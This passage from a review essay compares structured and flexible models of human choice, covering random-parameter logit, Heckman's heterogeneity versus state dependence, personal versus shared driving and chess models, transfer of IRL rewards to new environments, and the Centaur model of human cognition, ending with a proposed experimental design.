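Economists have long faced the same choice of model. They call differences in taste systematic when they follow recorded characteristics, such as income, and random when they don't. The standard way to handle random differences is a mixed logit, or random-parameter, model. *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020) defines its predictions as weighted averages of ordinary logit probabilities over a distribution of weights:

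P(A) = ∫ sigmoid(15 w_t − 4 w_c) p(w_t, w_c) dw_t dw_c

Here p describes how common each pair of weights is in the population. In a town where half the people are hurried and half are thrifty, the integral is the average of 88% and 12%. IRL can represent similar variation with a latent context, but it also estimates where each person falls in the distribution. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) gives the usual reason for using such models, which is that recorded characteristics often leave much of the variation in tastes unexplained.

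Mistakes in the systematic part of a model can appear as random differences between people. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* with 14,000 simulated choices between two travel options. The value of a traveller's time depended on income, full-time work, flexible hours and combinations of the three, with no hidden differences in taste. A random-parameter model that left out some of the combinations still found statistically significant random variation in the value of time.

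That model's log-likelihood on new data was −0.53, slightly better than the −0.55 of an ordinary logit model with the same omissions, and both predicted about 72% of choices correctly. A small neural network that calculated the value of time from the three recorded characteristics scored −0.47 and predicted 79%, almost matching a model with the correct formula. The Arctic study showed the same pattern. But Han and colleagues put no hidden differences in their data, so the experiment shows that a random-parameter model can find differences that don't exist. It doesn't show how often this happens with real travellers.

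### Fixed tastes, habits and passing conditions

Even when something unrecorded does affect behaviour, it may not be a lasting trait of the person. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why people who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. He illustrated the possible answers with people who repeatedly draw coloured balls from their own urns, where a red ball means that the person works:

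- Each person's urn has a different mixture of colours, which never changes. Past draws help to predict the next one because they reveal the mixture.
- Everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. Working makes later work more likely.
- Everyone starts with the same mixture, and after each draw chance replaces some of the balls, whatever the result. Past draws reveal hidden conditions that last for a while and then fade.

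The explanations can fit the same records and still have different consequences. In the town that is half hurried and half thrifty, 79% of people who take route A one day take it again the next, and 87% of those who take it two days in a row take it on the third. The same percentages can arise in a town where everyone starts out indifferent but each trip makes a person more likely to repeat it. Each person's choices can be modelled as draws from an urn, with a colour for each route. The percentages match if the urn starts with one ball of each colour and every draw adds 2.76 balls' worth of the colour drawn.

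If both towns close route B on the first day, everyone has to take route A. On the second day, 50% of commuters in the first town take route A, because their tastes haven't changed. In the second town, where commuters form habits, 79% do. Heckman describes a similar dispute about whether short-term measures against unemployment have lasting effects. He explains that long records of the same people can help to separate the explanations, but they can't always do so. When habits form equally on both routes, as in the second town, some distribution of fixed tastes would produce exactly the same records.

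In his data on married women past their childbearing years, having worked in the past made a woman more likely to work later, after he allowed for hidden differences between the women. Methods that handled those differences poorly greatly exaggerated the effect. The hidden differences also tended to fade over time, so a model that gave each woman a permanent trait would have been wrong too.

This matters for the Arctic ships because their past moves clearly help to predict the next one. The LSTM gave the actual moves 55% more probability than behavioural cloning did, so the current state leaves out a lot of useful information. A fixed context for each ship corresponds only to the first kind of urn. The 20 features include the direction of the destination but not the ship's current direction, and a ship that has just moved east will probably continue east, which is closer to the second kind.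 The ice data are monthly, so a few days of unusually heavy ice would be a temporary hidden condition of the third kind. Adding the previous move to the state would be a simple way to find out how much of the LSTM's advantage comes from direction alone.

### Drivers and chess players

Studies of people offer some evidence for personal models. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted linear rewards to recordings of cars on a Los Angeles highway. The features covered speed, comfort, distance from other cars, and how much a manoeuvre would force others to brake. For each five-second clip, the model ranked about 30 possible paths. The error was the distance from the car's real final position to the closest endpoint among the top three paths. Averaged over 100 drivers, it was 2.07 metres with a separate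 reward for each driver and 2.68 metres with a shared reward.

The difference is statistically significant, but it may not reflect lasting preferences. Each car was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, which the researchers divided into 50 clips of five seconds, so the clips must overlap. They chose 35 clips at random for training, so most of the 15 test clips share several seconds with the training data. The personal reward was also trained on the same minute of traffic it was tested on, whereas the shared one was trained on 150 clips of 20 cars. Both rewards were linear, and a nonlinear shared reward might have reduced the difference. When the model used forecasts of other cars' movements instead of their recorded paths, the errors were 2.32 metres for the personal reward and 2.72 metres for the shared one, which reduced the personal reward's advantage by about a third.

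A shared reward can also work well for new people. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted one set of weights to people driving small vehicles in pairs. The researchers tested each of the ten pairs with weights learned from the other nine. The model ranked the possible paths from worst (0) to best (1), and the path closest to the driver's actual path had an average rank of 0.898, where chance would give 0.5. They didn't report a comparison with personal weights, which might have done better.

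*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) controls for circumstances by comparing drivers within the same traffic scenario. Differences within a driving style were smaller than differences between styles, which makes it less likely that the styles merely reflect those circumstances. But telling styles apart is easier than showing that they improve predictions for a new driver.

Chess provides a fairer comparison, because the model's input includes the whole board and the shared and personal models can use the same network. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) started with Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of players at a given skill level, and continued training a separate copy on each of 400 people's games. The table shows the share of moves that each model predicted correctly, excluding each player's first five moves in every game.

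| Games by the player | Shared model for the player's skill level | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal models' gain is strong evidence that individuals differ in ways that the board and their skill level don't explain. Memorised openings don't explain the gain, because the personal models were still better at the thirtieth move, when only 0.02% of positions were in the training data. Extra training alone doesn't explain it either, because a model trained on one player did worse than Maia on other players.

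Learning personal differences can take a lot of data. With 1,000 games, a personal chess model was worse than the shared one, and the Arctic model had only three voyages from which to infer each ship's context. But retraining a whole network is an inefficient way to learn about one person. *Amadeus* (2026) describes later chess models that need far fewer games because they start from prototypes of existing players. It also describes models that represent each person by a short list of numbers within a shared network, much like a latent context.

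Like the Counter-Strike players, nearly all chess players want to win, so the hidden differences between them are mostly in skill and habit. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player 98.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.9% when they used only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. A reward function fitted to each player's games could explain the blunders only by treating them as moves the player wanted to make.

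## New environments as a test of capacity against inductive bias

On familiar data, a flexible model can match a structured one by memorising what people did. Suppose a researcher records that hurried commuters take route A on 94%, 88% and 73% of trips when the toll is $1, $4 and $8. A linear reward with the true weights reproduces all three figures, and so does a table with one entry per toll. If the toll rises to $20, the linear reward correctly predicts 12%. The table has no entry for $20, and its closest entry, for $8, gives 73%.

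The linear reward does better because it assumes that every extra dollar matters equally, which is still true at $20. But if the commuters' employer refunded any toll above $10 in full, they would pay nothing at $20 and take route A 95% of the time. The linear reward would still predict 12%, much further off than the table's 73%. A neural network could represent the refund, but it couldn't learn about it from tolls of $8 or less.

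In an environment unlike any in the data, a model's forecast depends on its inductive bias, and extra capacity can't make up for assumptions that no longer hold.

### What can change

Environments can change in at least four ways, and each tests a different assumption.

| What changes | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A commuter drives to a new destination on familiar roads | Her preferences don't depend on the destination |
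| Layout | A new toll road opens | The recorded features cover what she cares about, and matter as much on the new road as on the old ones |
| Dynamics | A left turn that led to the bridge now leads to the ferry | Her reward is for where she ends up, not for the turn itself |
| Task | The same commuter buys a train ticket | Something about her, such as the value she puts on time, holds beyond driving |

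A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the corrections for single road segments in the Google Maps study work for any destination, but a road that has just opened has no correction.

Any model that plans with a learned reward also assumes that people know about the change and plan as well as they did before. A commuter who hasn't heard that a bridge is closed will drive to it, so the forecast can be wrong even if the reward is right.

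### Predicting a driver who makes way

Other people are part of a self-driving car's environment, and its model of another driver has to predict how she will respond to manoeuvres that may be missing from the data. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared structured and flexible models of such a driver in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). The networks were small by today's standards and all the drivers were simulated, but the study varied both the amount and the source of the data, which few others have done.

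The robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead of it in the middle and right lanes. A driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of her, which works only because she slows down to let it in. A robot whose model doesn't predict that she will slow down will wait for her to pass and lose time.

The structured model gave the driver a linear reward with five features for distance from other cars, position in the lane, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. It learned the weights by IRL, then planned her response to each manoeuvre the robot was considering. The flexible model, a neural network with three layers of 128 units, predicted her response directly from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models started with recordings of her driving alone.

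In the first experiment, the structured model's assumptions were exactly right. The simulated driver cared about the same five features as the model, planned as the model assumed and knew the robot's plan in advance. Without further data, the robot could merge in front of her, because a driver who dislikes being close to other cars will make way for one that moves in. More data improved the robot's driving.

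The network's results depended on where its data came from:

- Recordings of the robot driving near her at a constant speed didn't help, because they showed her reacting only mildly.
- Recordings of the robot's own attempts didn't help either. The robot began by waiting for her to pass, so it never found out what would happen if it moved in.
- Adding recordings of the best possible manoeuvres did help, but the network needed about ten times as much data as the structured model.

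Swamy and colleagues write that the network eventually matched the structured model, but they also report that on average its robot still waited for the driver to pass. Either way, the same network failed with two sources of data and improved with a third, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures. The network needed either examples of a driver making way or an assumption to replace them.

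A real designer could not record the best possible manoeuvres in this way, because finding them requires a perfect model of the driver. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might work instead. They also tested a method that learned to drive without predicting the driver. It used several orders of magnitude more data and never performed nearly as well as the structured model, but it also had to learn how cars move, information the other methods were given.

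### When the structured model is wrong

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways to break the structured model's assumptions. One driver couldn't see cars in her blind spots, one swerved as soon as the robot turned slightly towards her lane, and one planned only a single step ahead. Another minded cars in front and behind more than cars beside her, another disliked having a car in her blind spot, and another could accelerate and steer only half as hard. A nervous driver stopped whenever a car came close behind her, and an aggressive one wanted to stay in front of the robot.

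The structured model did better at first with all of them. With enough data, the network caught up in most cases but never overtook it. The score measured how well the robot drove, so these results don't show that even a wrong structure predicts people better than no structure. With the aggressive driver, the structured model wrongly predicted that she would slow down. The robot planned only a short way ahead, and with a correct prediction it would have decided that merging wasn't worthwhile in that time. Merging was beneficial later, so the wrong prediction made the robot drive better.

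In a transfer test, the researchers trained both models on the original driver and used them with the changed ones. The structured model generally did better again. Three of the changes made the driver slower, so merging was even easier than before. The structured model kept predicting that merging would work, while the network predicted badly because the drivers' movements were unfamiliar. Both models performed as well as before with the driver who swerved early and the one who disliked cars in her blind spot, because these two behaved much like the original. The results show that a built-in assumption can remain useful when its details are wrong, but they don't show that it makes predictions more accurate.

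The task also affects how much prediction errors matter. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind the driver to make her move aside, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues designed the merging task so that the plan would depend more on the predictions. They expect that, in general, a flexible model would eventually perform better if it had enough of the right data.

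### Varied data in place of built-in structure

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, found that varied training data can partly replace a structured model. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to cook with a partner in the game Overcooked. In training, the partner was either a network that copied human players by behavioural cloning or a scripted "theory of mind" model, which listed the jobs to do, picked one and planned how to do it. They then tested the agents in situations where the right action was obvious, such as when someone had left a finished soup on a counter or the partner had stopped playing.

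The scripted model scored 86% on tests with unusual states, 95% on tests with unusual partners, and 75% on tests that required remembering what the partner had done. No trained agent scored above 65%. But the same researchers wrote the script and the tests, and used the script to check that the tests were reasonable, so its high scores are weak evidence that planners generally cope better than networks.

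Agents trained with one scripted partner handled unusual states better than agents trained with one cloned partner. This advantage disappeared when training games started from varied positions taken from human games, so broader data made up for a missing assumption, as it did with the merging driver.

The varied starting positions improved nearly all the test scores, but the agents' average reward with new simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so average reward alone would not have shown the improvement. The study trained and tested each agent in a single kitchen, so it covers new states and partners but not new layouts.

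### Training a new policy on an old reward

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's rewards on the maze with a moved barrier and the ant with two disabled legs. Yu and colleagues later used the same changes to test PEMIRL.

In the changed maze, a new policy trained on a learned reward that depended only on the state did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the new policy did about as badly as a copied one. On the damaged ant, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. The state-only reward had less capacity but transferred better because the true reward in these tasks also depended only on the state.

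A learned reward can also guide an agent poorly when the goal or starting point is new. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that maximum-entropy methods learn high rewards for the states the demonstrators visited and low rewards everywhere else. If four demonstrations approach a goal from four directions, the high rewards form an X centred on the goal. An agent that starts between the arms gets little indication of which way to go.

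Their own method adjusts the reward according to what a policy learns from it:

1. Let the policy explore, and improve it slightly using the current reward.
2. Compare the policy's actions with the demonstrators' actions in the demonstrated states.
3. Calculate how a change in the reward would have changed the improvement in step 1, and adjust the reward so that the policy moves closer to the demonstrators.

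The policy explores states the demonstrators never visited, so the reward has to be useful there too. In the example with four demonstrations, this produced a reward that rose towards the goal from every side. New policies starting from new places finished an average of 0.04 from the goal with this reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. A maximum-entropy method that calculated Z on a grid averaged 0.36, so poor sampling doesn't explain the difference. However, the results for both rival methods varied a lot between training runs.

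Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 20 cm, and the tests used larger cubes. Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the original one. The table shows how often the arm reached the target. The "new policy" columns show results for policies trained on a fixed reward in the test setting, while the "old policy" and behavioural cloning columns show results for policies with no further training.

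| Side of test cube | BC-IRL, new policy | AIRL, new policy | BC-IRL, old policy | AIRL, old policy | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

Both learned rewards were much more useful than a copied policy on moderately new targets, but AIRL's was no better than copying on the hardest ones. Both methods used neural networks to represent a reward that depended only on the state, so the gap between them probably comes from how they learned the reward, not from capacity. Comparing the new policies with the old ones is less fair, because the new ones could be trained on the new targets.

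AIRL's reward also contained more information about the goal than these scores suggest. When the researchers gave the new policy three times as much training in the four-demonstration task, it finished 0.08 from the goal, as close as AIRL had come from the original starting points. The reward had been highest near the goal all along, but the policy took a long time to learn to get there. A planner that compares every route on a road map could probably find the highest reward without training, so this slowness matters most when a policy has to learn by trial and error.

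### Rewards learned from two environments

Another way to keep one environment's peculiarities out of a reward is to learn it from several. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, did this with two simulated robots, with different legs disabled in each environment. In their method, T-IRL, one network compresses states from both environments into the same short description, and a separate network for each environment reconstructs the original states. A discriminator compares the demonstrators with the current policy using only the short descriptions. This pushes the reward towards what the environments have in common, such as the movement of the ant robot's body, and away from what a particular leg does.

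Gui and Doshi trained new policies on the learned rewards in a third environment with other legs disabled. In a separate test, they learned a reward from a robot arm feeding two people with different disabilities, then used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. The table shows the true reward in the new environment. I2L is an imitation method designed for changed dynamics, and f-IRL is another method based on maximum entropy. The expert shows what a good policy can achieve.

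| Method | Two-legged runner | Ant | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 167 | 57 | −92.1 |
| AIRL | 2,684 | 947 | −22.4 |
| f-IRL | 3,582 | 1,598 | −21.4 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | −10.1 |
| T-IRL | 4,746 | 2,918 | −3.8 |
| Expert | 7,590 | 5,554 | −1.2 |

T-IRL did best in all three, but a low score can mean either that a model learned a poor reward to begin with or that its reward transferred poorly. AIRL reached only 51% and 29% of the expert's score in the runner's two training environments and 35% in the new one, so much of its shortfall came from learning a poor reward in the first place. T-IRL fell from 87% and 79% to 63%, so its reward worked less well in the new environment. Transfer scores should therefore be reported alongside scores in the original environments.

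Scratching is the only new task among these tests, and the evidence from it is weaker. The new policy didn't depend entirely on the learned reward, because the simulator gave it a true reward when an episode ended. Feeding and scratching also share most of their structure, since in both the arm has to move its tip to a point on a person's body.

### Centaur and people in new experiments

All the demonstrators in these reward tests were simulated. The broadest test on people uses Centaur, a language model trained to predict choices in psychology experiments, which has no reward function or planner. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added a small set of trainable weights, equal to 0.15% of the original ones. They trained only the added weights, using 10.7 million choices by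 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each experiment was written out as text that included the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose.

The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for each kind of experiment. The table shows the log-likelihood in nats per decision.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
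| New people in familiar experiments | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | −0.51 | −0.63 | −0.61 |
| Choosing between three slot machines | −0.42 | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | −1.65 | −1.92 | none |

For new people, Centaur gave the actual choices about 13% more probability than the psychological models did. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same underlying task. The slot machine test changed the choices available only modestly, since the training data included experiments with two machines and with more than three. The psychological model did hardly better than guessing on that test, where guessing scores −1.10. Of these tests, only logical reasoning was an entirely new kind of task. Binz and colleagues also report good predictions in six further experiments outside the training data, including economic games and moral decisions.

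Centaur and Llama have almost the same number of parameters, so the gap between them comes from training on human choices. Centaur's advantage over the psychological models could come from its far greater capacity, the huge amount of text it has learned from, or its ability to adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit psychological models to each person, but this comparison tested the models on people they hadn't been fitted to. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from personalisation.

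Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur make a series of choices, with its own earlier choices as the history. In one task, the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will predict most of a person's choices correctly, but it will never switch machines when it plays alone. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this task better than Llama did, but it switched less reliably when it played alone, and in some runs it didn't switch at all.

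The evidence on another slot machine task is mixed. People explore more when they have more choices left. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone, it averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left, or people's improvement over a round. Both results could be correct, because a model can score about as well as people overall without choosing as they do at each point. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a model designed for the task predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

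Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what information Centaur uses by removing parts of the text from the four tasks in which it had done best. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks without the instructions, and also with false instructions to always choose the letter J. With only the letters people had chosen, it still beat the models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and doesn't really understand the tasks.

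This conclusion goes somewhat too far. Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text, so it does use the rest of the text. Ignoring the false instructions was also the right way to predict these people's choices, because they had never received those instructions. But the results point to a risk for transfer. People will tend to repeat their last choice in many laboratory tasks, so a model can carry this pattern to a new experiment without any information about what people want, but the pattern would help much less in predicting what drivers do when a bridge closes.

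Science (2025) reported other complaints, including that Centaur could recall too many digits and react faster than humans can. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related point about a task in which people can either plan ahead or repeat what worked before. It accepts that Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies, but notes that the model has no explicit mechanism for planning the first step.

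Some researchers already use Centaur in place of human participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. The researchers then checked the theories on ten experiments with people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also favours simulated participants, but recommends that researchers keep checking them against new human data.

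### A design that separates the causes

None of these studies varied capacity and assumptions separately with people in new environments. Schwarzer and colleagues came close when they used nearly the same network to predict either rewards or actions, but they kept the dynamics fixed and simulated the demonstrators. A fuller experiment would compare four models:

- a shared reward with a planner;
- a personal reward with a planner;
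- a shared policy without a planner;
- a personal policy without a planner.

All four models would use the same training data and networks with the same number of parameters. In the models with a planner, the network outputs a reward, which soft value iteration turns into behaviour, while in the other models the network outputs the probability of each action directly. The personal versions would also receive a few of each person's earlier trips. The models without a planner would need the map as an input, because the planner uses it. Otherwise, they could do worse because they lacked the map, and this could be mistaken for an effect of lacking a planner.

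Models with the same number of parameters can differ in capacity, because planning lets a small reward network produce complicated behaviour. The researchers should train each model in several sizes and compare versions that fit familiar behaviour equally well. If those versions still differ in how well they predict behaviour in a new environment, the difference is more likely to come from the models' assumptions.

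The tests would cover familiar and new people in both familiar and new environments, with separate results for each kind of change. Real people would have to make choices in the new environments so that the researchers could score predictions of those choices, as well as whether a new policy reaches its destination. This would be easiest in a driving simulator or a computer game, where the researchers could change the roads and tolls for each person.

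The experiment would also need simulated people with known differences in goals, as a positive control. Suppose half of them are hurried and half are thrifty, and the toll is $4. With three earlier trips from each person, the best possible personal model gains 0.28 nats over a shared one. If the personal models gain only 0.05, finding no gain with real people would mean little, as in the Arctic study. Other simulated groups should differ only in their habits, or not at all, to show whether the method reports differences in goals where there are none.

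The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Larger networks fit familiar behaviour better than small ones, with or without a planner | The small networks lacked capacity |
| All the models fit familiar behaviour equally well, but only those with a planner predict new environments | The planner's assumptions still hold there |
| Models without a planner catch up when the training data cover more environments | Varied data can replace the planner's assumptions |
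| Personal models predict new people better, but only in familiar environments | Earlier trips revealed habits or local circumstances |
| Personal rewards with a planner also predict new people better in new environments | People differ in something lasting, probably their goals or how consistently they choose |
| Personal models miss the planted differences | The experiment can't show whether real people have hidden differences |

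### Why a failure to transfer doesn't identify its cause

Both the linear reward and a neural network trained on lower tolls can fail at the $20 toll with the refund, but for different reasons. The researcher can find out why by adding trips at the new toll and fitting both models again. No pair of weights gives 88% at $4, 73% at $8 and 95% at $20, so the linear reward lacks the capacity to represent this behaviour with its present features. The network can fit all three figures, so it had enough capacity, but it had neither the data nor an assumption that would have led it to the right answer.

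This check is limited because even the largest shared network will still fail after refitting if the employer refunds tolls for only some staff and nobody recorded who was refunded.

Training can also stop too early, as happened with AIRL's reward in the four-demonstration task. The researcher can rule this out by training for longer, or by using an exact planner if the environment is small enough.

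People may also need time to adjust to a new environment. In the first week after a toll rise, many commuters might still take their usual route, so a model with the right reward would predict badly, while a table of their past routes would predict well. If slow adjustment is the cause, the model's predictions should improve over the following weeks without retraining.
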